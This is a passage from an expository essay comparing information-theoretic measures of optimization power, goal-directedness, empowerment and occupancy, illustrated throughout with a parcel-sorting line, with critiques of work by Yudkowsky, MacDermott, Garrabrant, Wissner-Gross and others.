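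Requiring the agent to use information doesn't solve the problem. With the eight-position lever, an operator who sends every parcel to the shredder has to know each parcel's course, so he uses 3 bits of information and removes 3 bits of entropy. An operator who sends every parcel to bin 8 uses and removes the same amounts. These figures show that both operators know where the parcels are heading, but not which one is destroying them. To tell the operators apart, someone has to rank the bins from worse to better. Measures of optimization power use such a ranking to calculate how likely an outcome at least as good would have been without the agent.

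## Measuring success against a goal in bits

Optimization power measures, in bits, how far an agent beats chance at getting what it wants. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks the outcomes from worst to best by the agent's preferences and asks how likely an outcome at least as good as the actual one would have been without the agent. With P₀ as the baseline distribution, an outcome x scores

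OP(x) = −log₂ P₀(outcomes at least as good as x)

On the undisturbed sorting line, a parcel has a 1/8 chance of reaching bin 8, so bin 8 scores 3 bits. It has a 2/8 chance of reaching bin 7 or better, so bin 7 scores 2 bits. Every outcome is at least as good as the shredder, so the shredder scores 0 bits. An agent's score is the average score of the outcomes it produces.

| Where parcels land | Outcome entropy | Expected utility | Optimization power |
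|---|---|---|---|
| Always bin 8 | 0 bits | 7 | 3 bits |
| Bins 7 and 8 equally often | 1 bit | 6.5 | 2.5 bits |
| Always bin 5 | 0 bits | 4 | 1 bit |
| Scattered, with no agent | 3 bits | 3.5 | 1.09 bits |
| Always bin 1 | 0 bits | 0 | 0 bits |

An agent that fills bin 8 and one that fills the shredder narrow the outcomes equally, but the first scores 3 bits and the second scores 0.

Yudkowsky describes the quantity as negative entropy relative to a preference ordering. His example is a switch in an unknown position that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing it to "saved" removes 1 bit of entropy from the switch, and the second law of thermodynamics requires at least as much entropy to appear elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. Total physical entropy doesn't fall, but nobody cares about the photon. He argues that the second law would make optimization impossible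 if people cared equally about every detail of the universe.

### Bits as evidence of an optimizer

Yudkowsky also treats a high score as evidence that an optimizer is at work, which raises the question of how an observer knows the goal. Someone could look at any sequence of 30 coin tosses and claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and so scored 30 bits. Yudkowsky therefore subtracts the bits needed to describe the goal, much as minimum description length counts the bits needed to describe a model. Describing one sequence of 30 tosses takes 30 bits, so the claim gains nothing. Describing a favorite bin takes 3 bits, so one parcel in that bin also gains nothing, but ten in a row score 30 bits, or 27 after the subtraction.

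Ten successes in a row could also come from a fixed chute. Yudkowsky would talk about an optimizer only if no simpler mechanical description predicts as well. If a coin always lands heads, we can say so without adding that it wants to land heads. The chute and a clever router both score 3 bits, so the observer has to judge separately whether a simpler description is enough.

One reader objected that a positive score can be evidence against an optimizer. The score uses the probability of doing at least this well, while the evidence depends on the probability of exactly what happened. If a router sends every parcel to bin 8 whenever it is on, a parcel in bin 7 scores 2 bits but proves the router is off.

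### Effort, wealth and the size of the gaps

Optimization power depends on the outcome, not on how hard it was to reach. Another reader compared an optimizer that climbs a single hill with one that finds the highest peak among many. If the two summits are equally rare in their landscapes, both optimizers get the same score, though the first only had to keep going uphill. Yudkowsky replied that effort depends on the searcher, because a problem that is hard for one mind may be trivial for another, and that he wanted a measure that did not depend on any way of searching. He agreed that it is more complicated to measure how impressive a solution seems to people. For example, people credit the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue once, for writing it, although the machine has to find good moves in every game.

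A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores far more bits. Most of that difference comes from the choice of baseline. If the baseline is pressing one of the two buttons at random, the best world scores 1 bit and the taco scores 0.

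*How to measure optimisation power* and *Can you make sense of Shane Legg’s objection, then?* defend the measure by saying that it already accounts implicitly for computing resources. An AI with a year to produce something will score zero if it relies on an exhaustive search that takes longer. This is true when resource use changes the outcome. But two routers that both fill bin 8 score 3 bits each, even if one uses a thousand times as much electricity.

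The economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguishes optimization power from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. A warehouse owner who pays for a router gets the same 3 bits as the engineer who could design one. One reader suggested that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when someone buys a phone instead of inventing it. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw optimization power in a single domain. His next post, which *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarizes, divides optimization power by the resources used.

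A third objection is that a ranking doesn't show how far apart the outcomes are. Bin 7 scores 2 bits whether it is almost as good as bin 8 or barely better than bin 6. Yudkowsky suggested that someone who knows the utilities could instead score plans, by how unlikely a random plan is to have an expected utility at least as high. Suppose there are nine equally likely plans: leaving the line alone, or fixing a chute above one of the eight bins. Leaving the line alone scores 0.85 bits because five of the nine plans, counting itself, are at least as good. Fixing the chute above bin 5 scores 1.17 bits because four are. These scores put the two plans in the right order, unlike those in the table above. But the method still uses only a ranking, now of plans, and the scores depend on which plans are on the list.

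In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Matt MacDermott tried to include the gaps by replacing probabilities with shares of utility. His version uses the fraction of the baseline's expected utility, measured upward from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. For bin 8 this is 7/28, or 2 bits. He rejected the idea because adding an imaginary outcome that is terrible and never happens changes the score. Such an outcome pushes the score toward Yudkowsky's, because all the real outcomes become almost equally far above the worst. With an imaginary outcome of utility −1,000, bin 8 scores 2.99 bits. MacDermott mistakenly thought the score could be pushed as low as anyone liked, but his objection still holds, since something with no chance of happening shouldn't affect the score.

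### Utility as a description length

John Wentworth's approach in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* is to turn the utilities themselves into bits. Choose any positive number α and build a model q that gives better outcomes higher probabilities, as the preference distribution in the dark-room example did with α = 1:

q(x) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z

Z is the sum of 2^(αu(x)) over all the outcomes, so that the probabilities add up to 1. (If there are infinitely many outcomes, the sum may be infinite and the construction fails.) A code built on q needs −log₂ q(x) bits to describe outcome x, which equals log₂ Z − αu(x). The average length is therefore

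E[−log₂ q(X)] = log₂ Z − α × (expected utility)

The agent can't change Z, so it minimizes the average description length exactly when it maximizes expected utility.

Like any average log loss, this length is an entropy plus a KL divergence:

E[−log₂ q(X)] = H(X) + D(p‖q)

Here p is the distribution that the agent brings about, so the second term measures how far the outcomes are from the target model. Maximizing expected utility minimizes the sum of the two terms, so the agent can make the world less predictable if this lowers the target term by more than it raises the entropy term. For example, with α = 1, removing a chute from above the shredder raises the entropy term by 3 bits and lowers the target term by 6.5 bits, so the description becomes 3.5 bits shorter.

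The split also depends on what we record. Suppose a device draws a random number from 1 to 8 for each parcel, and the agent can send the parcel either to the bin with that number or to bin 8. If we record only the bin, choosing bin 8 lowers the entropy from 3 bits to 0. If we record the number too, the entropy is 3 bits in both cases, because the number has 3 bits of entropy and the bin adds none. Wentworth uses the same method, with a coin and a die, to rewrite a problem so that its entropy is fixed. If the target model treats all eight numbers alike, the agent's choices stay the same, but the whole 3.5-bit advantage of bin 8 over scattering appears in the target term. Whether an expected-utility maximizer reduces entropy can therefore depend on how we describe its problem.

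The equivalence gives a correct order of preference, but its bits don't measure an amount of optimization. Utilities have no natural unit, so if all of them are doubled, they still describe the same agent, yet doubling them has the same effect on the model as doubling α.

| Utilities multiplied by | Description length, always bin 8 | Description length, scattered | Bits saved by choosing bin 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
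| 0.1 | 2.67 | 3.02 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 4.49 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 7.42 | 7 |

The agent would make the same choices in every row. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that the extra bits are just extra units of expected utility. Yudkowsky's score for bin 8 is 3 bits in all three rows, because multiplying the utilities by a positive number doesn't change their order.

### Six requirements

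In August 2023, MacDermott and his collaborators asked what a measure of optimization based on utilities would have to look like. They wanted a counterpart to Shannon's theory, and listed six requirements for a score that depends on the baseline P₀, the distribution P that the agent achieves, and the utilities:

- a small change in the utilities or in either distribution causes only a small change in the score
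- multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged
- adding the same number to all the utilities leaves it unchanged
- the score is zero if the agent leaves expected utility at its baseline value
- a higher expected utility always means a higher score
- if an agent chooses at random between two behaviors, its score is the probability-weighted average of their scores

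They proved that every measure that meets these requirements is a rescaled expected utility. Writing EU for expected utility, it must have the form

OP = c × [EU(P) − EU(P₀)]

where c is positive and can depend on the baseline and the utilities, but not on what the agent achieved.

The sixth requirement does most of the work. Any distribution is a mixture of certain outcomes, so each outcome x must have a score f(x) of its own, and the agent's score must be the average of f. Now compare a certain delivery to bin 5, with utility 4, with a gamble that sends the parcel to bin 8 with probability t and to bin 1 otherwise. The gamble has the higher expected utility when t is above 4/7 and the lower one when t is below 4/7. By the fifth requirement, the same must be true of the scores. The gamble's score changes in a straight line as t changes, so the two scores are equal at 4/7:

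f(5) = 4/7 × f(8) + 3/7 × f(1)

The same argument applies to every bin, so plotting the scores against the utilities gives a straight line, f(x) = cu(x) + d. The baseline must score zero, so d = −c × EU(P₀). Doubling the utilities can't change the score, so c must halve when they double.

(Strictly, the theorem has to exclude an agent that is indifferent among all outcomes. If we shrink every utility toward zero, the score stays the same by the second requirement, yet it must suddenly become zero when the utilities are all equal.)

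We could set c to 1 divided by the gap between the best and worst utilities. Always filling bin 8 then scores 0.5, scattering scores 0, and always filling the shredder scores −0.5. This scale is sensible, but it involves no logarithm or bits. MacDermott and his collaborators had hoped to find a quantity that reveals something expected utility doesn't. They accept that a cleverer choice of c might still provide one, but regard the result as evidence against the analogy with information theory.

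Yudkowsky's measure meets the second, third and sixth requirements and fails the other three. An example with three outcomes, which have utilities of 0, 3 and 4 and a baseline probability of 1/3 each, shows that it fails the fifth.

| Result | Expected utility | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| Middle outcome for certain | 3 | log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.58 bits |
| Worst or best, equally likely | 2 | 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × log₂ 3 ≈ 0.79 bits |

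The gamble scores higher despite its lower expected utility because the logarithm weights the best outcome heavily and the ranking doesn't reflect how close the middle outcome is to it. The parcels show the same fault, since always filling bin 5 scores slightly less than letting them scatter. Subtracting the baseline's 1.09 bits from every score would give scattering a score of zero, but always filling bin 5 would then score below zero despite its higher expected utility. The measure also fails the continuity requirement, because if bin 7 improves until it is exactly as good as bin 8, the score for bin 8 suddenly drops from 3 bits to 2.

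The fifth requirement can be disputed. One reader imagined someone who wants money and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays better, it must get the higher score under the requirement, even though the robbery is harder to pull off. The reply was that we may want to credit only useful optimization. A measure of difficulty would have to drop the requirement, and the theorem would then not apply to it.

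### Garrabrant's smallest disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, another researcher on agency, suggested a measure that gives up the sixth requirement. It treats KL divergence as the amount by which an agent has disturbed the world, and credits the agent only with the smallest disturbance that would have done as well:

OP⁺ = min D(P₀‖P′), over all distributions P′ with EU(P′) ≥ EU(P)

An agent that rearranges everything without improving expected utility gets no credit. If it lowers expected utility, its score is negative. The size of that score is the smallest divergence D(P‖P′) from the agent's outcome distribution P to any distribution P′ that is at least as good as the baseline.

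| Where parcels land | Yudkowsky | Garrabrant |
|---|---|---|
| Always bin 8 | 3 bits | infinite |
| Bins 7 and 8 equally often | 2.5 bits | 1.91 bits |
| Always bin 5 | 1 bit | 0.03 bits |
| Scattered, with no agent | 1.09 bits | 0 bits |
| Always bin 1 | 0 bits | −1 bit |

Garrabrant's scores follow the order of expected utility, and the shredder finally scores below doing nothing. (It scores −1 bit because a distribution that sends half the parcels to the shredder and half to bin 8 is as good as the baseline.)

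The infinite score comes from the order of the two distributions in the formula. D(P₀‖P′) is infinite whenever P′ rules out an outcome that the baseline allows, and always filling bin 8 rules out the other seven bins. If the order is reversed, always filling bin 8 scores 3 bits and dividing the parcels between bins 7 and 8 scores 1.62. But the score for bin 8 again drops from 3 bits to 2 when bin 7 becomes equally good, so the reversed version is not continuous either.

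Without the sixth requirement, single outcomes have no scores. Suppose a router sends parcels to bin 8 but is switched on for only half of them. In the reversed version it scores 0.45 bits, not half of 3. A tester has to estimate the whole distribution first, and can't just score each parcel as it lands and average the results. MacDermott and his collaborators compare this to having entropy without the information content of individual messages.

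### Goal-directedness as predictability

A different approach measures how much a goal helps us predict what a system does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a number called maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

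In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes toward it 80% of the time. To score the mouse against the goal of getting cheese, they first need to know how a cheese-seeker of any given competence would behave. For each level of success, they take the policy that achieves it with the most randomness, because this assumes nothing beyond the success itself. For a single decision, these policies all have the form

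π_β(a|s) = 2^(β × EU(a|s)) / Z(s)

where s is what the agent observes and a is its action. At β = 0 the choice is random, a large β means nearly always choosing the best action, and a negative β means avoiding it. They then find the β that best predicts the real behavior, and compare the prediction with a random guess among the m available actions:

MEG = max over β of E[log₂ π_β(A|S) − log₂(1/m)]

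The best prediction for this mouse is an 80% chance of going toward the cheese. Its log loss is 0.72 bits, compared with 1 bit for a random guess, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which give 0.19 and 0.69.)

Choosing the best β removes the arbitrary scale from Wentworth's bits. With β fixed at 1 in the paper's natural-logarithm version, and utilities of 1 for cheese and −1 for none, the log loss on the perfect mouse is 0.18 bits. Doubling the utilities cuts this to 0.026 bits, even though the mouse behaves the same way. MEG halves β when the utilities double, so the prediction and the score stay the same. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect, so the forecaster who predicts every landing but touches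 nothing scores zero for any goal concerning the bins.

For operators who see each parcel's course and use the eight-position lever, MEG gives these scores for the goal of reaching higher-numbered bins:

| Operator | MEG |
|---|---|
| Always fills bin 8 | 3 bits |
| Divides parcels equally between bins 7 and 8 | 1.62 bits |
| Always fills bin 5 | 0.03 bits |
| Always fills the shredder | 3 bits |

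The first three scores match Garrabrant's measure with the order reversed. For one decision with a random baseline, both calculations find the distribution closest to random that achieves the same expected utility. The fourth score differs because MEG allows β to be negative, so knowing the goal is just as useful for predicting someone who always does the worst thing as someone who always does the best. The paper defends this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely the performance is to be an accident. It also suggests making the score negative when the system does worse than random, which would give the operator who fills the shredder a score of −3 bits.

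If we don't know a system's goal, we can choose a variable that its goal may depend on, such as the final bin, and take the highest MEG for any utility function over that variable. The operators who always fill bin 8, bin 5 or the shredder then score 3 bits each. These scores show that each operator steers parcels to a particular place, but not whether one place is better than another.

The choice of variable can make the result trivial. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for goals about its own actions, because we can invent a utility function that rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes. If we leave out the variable that the system's goal is about, its score can be misleadingly low. This is less of a problem for distant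 goals, because if decisions affect a later variable only through an earlier one, the system is at least as goal-directed toward the earlier variable. For example, an operator who steers parcels to please customers, and can affect the customers only through the bins, will appear at least as goal-directed toward the bins as toward the customers.

In small experiments, an agent crossed a 40-square grid toward a goal while wind sometimes pushed it toward a cliff. MEG fell toward zero as the researchers replaced more of the best policy's moves with random ones. They also enlarged the goal from one square to four and tested the best policy for each size. MEG for the true goal fell as the goal grew, because success on an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. But when the researchers let the method use any utility function over the squares, MEG stayed high, because the agent always headed for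 the nearest goal squares and so seemed to have a narrower goal than it did.

MEG is best read as an amount of evidence about behavior in one setting. Ten independent parcels can provide 30 bits where one provides 3, even if the operator is no more capable. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different parts of the environment. The method also requires running other policies in the same environment, so a log of past behavior isn't enough. The paper warns that the calculation may be impractical for large problems.

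### Rare but valid outcomes

Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, tries to measure intelligence without starting from rewards. He defines it as making rare but valid trajectories more likely. Let V be a set of valid trajectories whose total probability under the baseline is a small number δ. If the system raises this probability to P(V), its *rare-valid lift* is

I = (P(V) − δ) / δ

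If V contains only bin 8, δ is 1/8 and a router that always fills bin 8 has a lift I of 7. The base-2 logarithm of 1 + I is 3 bits, the same as the router's optimization power. A system scores high only if its outcomes are valid and would rarely happen by themselves. A machine that types random letters scores low because, although each string it produces is very rare, almost none of them are valid.

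Chattopadhyay uses lift to compare very different systems on one scale. Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast gas molecules from slow ones, ranks highest. If it lowers the entropy of a gas by 10⁻¹⁹ joules per kelvin, its lift is about 10³¹⁴⁶. An expert human writer has a lift of about 5 × 10¹⁴, and GPT-5, a language model from 2025, has a lift of about 6 × 10¹³.

The last two figures depend more on assumptions than on measurements. Chattopadhyay takes an existing estimate of 5 × 10²¹ interpretable English sentences and assumes that about 10⁷ of them are exemplary (2,000 great works with 5,000 sentences each). He also assumes that an expert who tries to write an exemplary sentence always succeeds, so the expert's lift is the ratio of the two numbers.

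Chattopadhyay compares the entropy of GPT-5's prose, 0.74 bits per character, with 0.77 for books from Project Gutenberg. Over 100 characters the difference is 3 bits, so he estimates that GPT-5 is one eighth as likely as an expert to write an exemplary sentence. This calculation can't support a ranking of GPT-5 against human writers. Nobody judged the sentences, and by the same formula, random letters and spaces, at 4.75 bits per character, would be about 2³⁹⁸ times as likely as the expert to produce an exemplary sentence, which is impossible if the expert always succeeds. Chattopadhyay calls the calculation an order-of-magnitude estimate and warns elsewhere in the paper that entropy and lift need not rise together.

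His main theorem is meant to show that high lift requires an accurate internal simulation. Let Φ be the share of the rare valid set, weighted by baseline probability, that the system's simulation identifies, and let α be the largest factor by which the system can raise the probability of anything it has identified. Then

I ≤ (α − 1)Φ

If α is 8 and the simulation identifies half the set, the lift can't exceed 3.5. But the theorem assumes that valid outcomes the simulation misses never become more likely. A chute above bin 8 has no simulation, so Φ is zero, yet it makes bin 8 eight times as likely. The theorem also concerns the lift that a system could achieve inside its own simulation, so an observer can't use it to infer a simulation from a high lift in the real world.

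Whether the measure avoids goals depends on what "valid" means. Chattopadhyay's criteria include semantic coherence, viability, task relevance and functional success. The last two are goals in all but name. If we give each trajectory in V a utility of 1 and every other trajectory 0, the lift becomes

I = [EU(P) − EU(P₀)] / EU(P₀)

This is a rescaled expected utility of the form the six requirements allow. Its utility function differs from an ordinary one only in having two grades, so it can't show that bin 7 is almost as good as bin 8.

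For physical systems, however, Chattopadhyay counts a trajectory as valid whenever the laws of physics allow it. This standard includes no goal, so a parcel in the shredder is as valid as one in bin 8. If the baseline is the old router, which sent 90% of parcels to bin 8, and V is the other seven bins, which are valid and rare, then a new router that sends every parcel to bin 8 has a lift of −1, and a machine that shreds every parcel has a lift of 9.

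## Measuring the options an agent keeps open

An operator who can send a parcel to any of the eight bins has options that a chute above bin 8 lacks, even on a day when both put every parcel in bin 8. Several theories offer ways to measure this difference. According to some of them, intelligent behavior also keeps as many futures possible as it can, which sounds like the opposite of reducing uncertainty about the future.

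### Empowerment

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of an agent's control over its surroundings, which they called *empowerment*. They treat the world as a communication channel. The agent sends an action, or a planned sequence of actions, and receives whatever its sensors register afterwards. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the largest mutual information the agent could create between its actions A and the later reading S′:

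E = max I(A;S′) = max [H(S′) − H(S′|A)]

The maximum is over all the ways of distributing probability among the actions.

A selector has eight positions, one for each bin. If the operator uses the positions equally often, the parcel's bin has 3 bits of entropy. None is left once we know the position, so the selector's empowerment is 3 bits. A coarser selector has four positions, each of which drops the parcel into one of two neighboring bins at random. The bin still has 3 bits of entropy, but 1 bit remains once we know the position, so the empowerment is 2 bits. A fixed chute has an empowerment of 0. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes that this is true of any agent whose actions all lead to the same next state.

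Taking the maximum matters when some actions have unreliable results. Suppose a lever has one position for bin 1, one for bin 8, and a third that picks between those two bins at random. An operator who used all three equally often would get only 0.67 bits of mutual information. The lever's empowerment is 1 bit, which he would get by using the first two positions equally often and never using the third.

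The action probabilities that reach the maximum serve only to measure the channel. *Empowerment* (2013) points out that even an agent that seeks empowerment does not choose its actions with those probabilities. An operator with the eight-position selector has 3 bits of empowerment whether he uses it to shred every parcel, uses it to fill bin 8, or sleeps beside it.

When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in the time allowed. According to *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), an agent that maximizes empowerment in such a world goes to the state from which it can reach the most others. Suppose a trolley stands at one of eight bins in a row and can move one bin left, move one bin right or stay put. In two moves it can reach five bins from bin 4, or 2.32 bits, but only three from bin 8, or 1.58 bits.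 The trolley would therefore head for the middle of the row. With seven moves, it can reach all eight bins from anywhere, so it has no reason to go to the middle.

Empowerment also depends on what the agent can see before it acts. The lever in Ashby's example only shifts parcels along from their original courses. If the operator can't see a parcel's course, all eight bins are equally likely whichever lever position he chooses, so his empowerment is 0 bits. If he can see the course, he can send the parcel to any bin, so his empowerment is 3 bits. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) calls the first figure general empowerment and the second context-dependent empowerment.

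For a short list of actions, a computer can find the capacity with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which adjusts the action probabilities repeatedly until the mutual information stops rising. *Efficient Empowerment* describes this as too expensive for a robot to do as it moves. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) instead approximates the effect of small actions by a linear formula and adds noise to the sensor, because a perfectly precise sensor would make the capacity infinite. With one direction of movement, the result is

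E = ½ log₂(1 + P/N)

where P is the variance that the actions can produce in the reading and N is the variance of the noise. If P is 15 times N, the empowerment is 2 bits. If the modeler assumes five times as much noise, it falls to 1 bit for the same robot, so anyone who reports such a figure should report the noise with it.

### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a direct physical link between intelligence and the maximization of entropy. They consider all the paths that a system could follow over the next τ seconds as random disturbances push it around. The causal path entropy of its present state X₀ measures how varied these paths are:

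S_c(X₀,τ) = −k_B Σ Pr(path|X₀) ln Pr(path|X₀)

(Boltzmann's constant, k_B, puts the entropy in physical units, and for continuous paths the sum becomes an integral.) They then add a force that pushes the system in the direction in which this entropy rises fastest:

F = T_c ∇S_c

T_c sets the strength of the force. An agent would need a model of its world to work out the force's direction, and Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that it could use the model to sample many possible futures.

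They simulated four systems with this force, none of which had a stated goal. A particle in a box moved to the center. A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole up and balanced it upright. From that position, the cart could most easily swing the pole to any other angle. In a test based on animal experiments, a disc too wide to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed a third disc stuck inside. In another such test, two discs in separate compartments pushed down on the two ends of a string at the same time, which pulled an object within reach.

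However, the results depended partly on how the puzzles were designed. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and the drag so that pulling the string together was far more effective than pulling it alone. They also report that the interesting behavior arose when the force was strong compared with the system's own dynamics and τ was long enough, for example, longer than the pole takes to swing through a semicircle.

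The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked the work in the *New Yorker*, complaining in part that the physics was made up, since real particles don't behave this way. The science writer Philip Ball answered that physicists often learn something by asking what would happen under a different law. But Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, withdrew part of his defense after watching a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's company, Entropica. According to the video, the software could make money trading stocks without being told to. Ball still found the paper modest and interesting, but thought the video's claims went far beyond its evidence.

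A more serious objection is that the force may be zero in these very examples. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, notes that when each step depends only on the present state, the entropy of a path is the sum of the average entropies of its steps. Suppose a particle on an endless row moves left or right with equal probability. Each step adds 1 bit, so a ten-step path has 10 bits of entropy wherever the particle starts, and the force is zero. Kappen shows that the same holds in discrete time for any system whose steps depend only on the present state and whose noise is equal everywhere, including the box and the pole.

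Wissner-Gross and Freer rely on walls to make some positions better than others. If a particle beside a wall bounces off it and ends up where a push the other way would have taken it, two paths merge and the entropy falls. Kappen replies that the paper's collisions are elastic, so each bounced path is a mirror image of one that never met the wall, and the entropy doesn't fall. His reply holds if a path records momentum as well as position, because the bounced and direct paths then stay distinct, but they can merge if it records only position. Kappen also allows that hidden variables might explain the tool use and the cooperation, because when part of the state is hidden, the entropy of the paths is no longer the sum of the entropies of their steps, but he doesn't think they can explain the box or the pole.

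### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose a similar idea without the physics. In their view, animals don't move in order to get food. They eat in order to keep moving, and the goal of behavior is to "occupy" as wide a range of future actions and states as possible. The value of a state s is

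V(s) = E Σ γᵗ [α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ,aₜ)]

The weight α applies to variety in the agent's actions, β applies to variety in what follows from each action, and γ, which is below 1, reduces the weight of later steps.

They also prove that entropy is the only suitable measure of occupancy. Let C(p) be the gain from following a path of probability p. They require that rarer paths bring larger gains, that C varies smoothly, and that the expected gain from a two-step path equals the sum of the expected gains from its steps. A path made of steps with probabilities p and q has probability pq, so the gains have to satisfy

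C(pq) = C(p) + C(q)

The only smooth functions that do this are multiples of the logarithm, so the expected gain is an entropy. The proof resembles Shannon's and has a similar limit. It shows how to measure occupancy but gives no reason to maximize it. It also doesn't determine α, β and γ, which the designer must choose.

A state has a value of zero if the agent can never leave it and its only available action is to stay put. The agent therefore avoids death without being told to survive, although the experimenters decide what counts as death, such as starvation, being caught by a cat, or letting a pole tilt by more than 36 degrees. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) suggests that these agents look purposeful because they take later entropy into account. If an agent has 3 bits of choice at every step and γ is 0.99, its whole future has a value of 300 bits. Walking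 straight to food for ten steps, with no variety, reduces that value by about 29 bits, which is a small loss if the agent would otherwise starve.

In a simulated grid with four rooms and a food source in each, an occupancy maximizer visited all the rooms but went almost straight to food when its energy was low. A random walker died early, and an agent rewarded for food spent most of its time beside one source. In another grid, a mouse had to lure a cat away from the food by leading it around an obstacle. A mouse that maximized occupancy ran clockwise and counterclockwise about equally often, while one rewarded only for staying alive ran clockwise up to 90% of the time. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk, jump and spin with no reward except for not falling or rising too high.

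Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave the reward-seeking agents enough random moves to match the occupancy maximizers' lifespans. This makes the comparison fairer and shows that random moves alone don't produce the same variety. But the reward-seeking agents weren't rewarded for variety, so their lower variety isn't surprising. The occupancy maximizer also maximizes an expected sum of rewards, but its reward depends on how probable its own actions and their results are.

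### Wide options and sure control

The selectors show how far these theories conflict with the claim that intelligence reduces uncertainty. Add a broken lever with eight positions that have no effect, so that parcels scatter whichever one the operator chooses. For a single parcel, with every position used equally often and α and β both equal to 1, the figures in bits are:

| Device | Entropy of the bin | Entropy of the bin, given the position | Empowerment | Occupancy |
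|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selector for any bin | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Selector for a pair of bins | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fixed chute | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken lever | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

Empowerment is the entropy of the bin minus the entropy that remains given the position. It is high when many outcomes are possible before the operator chooses and his choice determines which one occurs. High empowerment is therefore compatible with reducing uncertainty. If the operator chooses bin 8 every time, he reduces the outcome entropy to zero but still has 3 bits of empowerment, because he could have chosen other bins.

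Occupancy adds the remaining entropy instead of subtracting it. For one parcel it is H(A) + H(X|A), so the broken lever scores highest, at 6 bits. Setting β to zero removes the reward for noise, but the broken lever then ties with the working selector at 3 bits. Causal path entropy also gives both devices 3 bits if random disturbances move the lever and we record only the bin.

Control does matter to an occupancy maximizer over a longer period, when it needs control to stay alive. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this by making one of the four rooms noisy, so that the agent jumped to a random neighboring square whatever it did. Agents with a higher β spent more time in the noisy room. Agents with a higher γ spent less, because they couldn't count on reaching food from there. In another simulation, the agent could open a fence that confined its randomly wandering pet. It left the fence open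 about half the time when β was 0 and almost always when β was 1. The researchers call this a basic form of altruism, but the formula would reward the agent equally for letting parcels scatter, provided that the agent's own future was safe.

The empowerment maximizers in their comparison behaved with much less variety. They moved back and forth between the middle of a room and the food, and they held the pole upright, where small pushes give the most control. Agents that minimized a form of expected free energy also kept to a small part of each environment. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues count this lack of variety against both theories, but it favors empowerment for someone who wants a machine that does what its operator chooses.

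### Influence in both directions

Empowerment measures how much an agent can affect what it observes. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, add plasticity, which measures how much an agent's observations affect its actions. They use directed information for both. For the influence of actions A on observations O over n steps, it is

I(A→O) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

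Each term measures only how much the actions improve a forecast that already uses all the earlier observations. An agent turns observations into actions and an environment turns actions into observations, so their roles are interchangeable, and the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. In a poker game between Alice and Bob, Alice's influence on Bob is the same quantity as Bob's responsiveness to Alice.

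The two influences also compete, because together they make up the mutual information between everything the agent does and everything it sees:

I(A→O) + I(O→A) = I(A;O)

This total can't exceed the entropy of the actions, so an operator with eight lever positions has at most 3 bits per parcel to divide between influencing and being influenced. If he sets a working selector at random, he has 3 bits of empowerment and no plasticity. If he instead always obeys a customer who names a random bin for each parcel, he has 3 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. His empowerment is zero even though every parcel goes where he sends it, because anyone who has heard the order can already predict the bin.

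The limit applies to the influence a particular agent exerts. The selector's capacity remains 3 bits because the operator could start ignoring the orders. So Abel and colleagues' finding that an agent can't maximize both quantities at once doesn't mean that a flexible learner must have poor tools.

Plasticity isn't quite the same as learning, either. Every agent has zero plasticity in an environment that contains no randomness. Someone who discovers which bin a fixed chute is above has learned something, but the chute could not have behaved differently, so by this measure it had no influence on him. Abel and colleagues suggest variants that measure how observations affect an agent's memory or policy. They also speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. That would rule out both the fixed chute and the perfect forecaster who watches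 every parcel and changes nothing.

### Do universal agents seek empowerment?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make a much larger claim. It concerns AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which forecasts with a mixture of programs like Solomonoff's and chooses whatever has the highest expected reward. Nobody can compute AIXI, and a variant called Self-AIXI approximates it by learning to predict its own actions. Variational empowerment is an estimate of empowerment that uses a learned guess about which actions led to an outcome. In Hayashi and Takahashi's derivation it equals

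E_var = E − Σ D(π*‖ζ)

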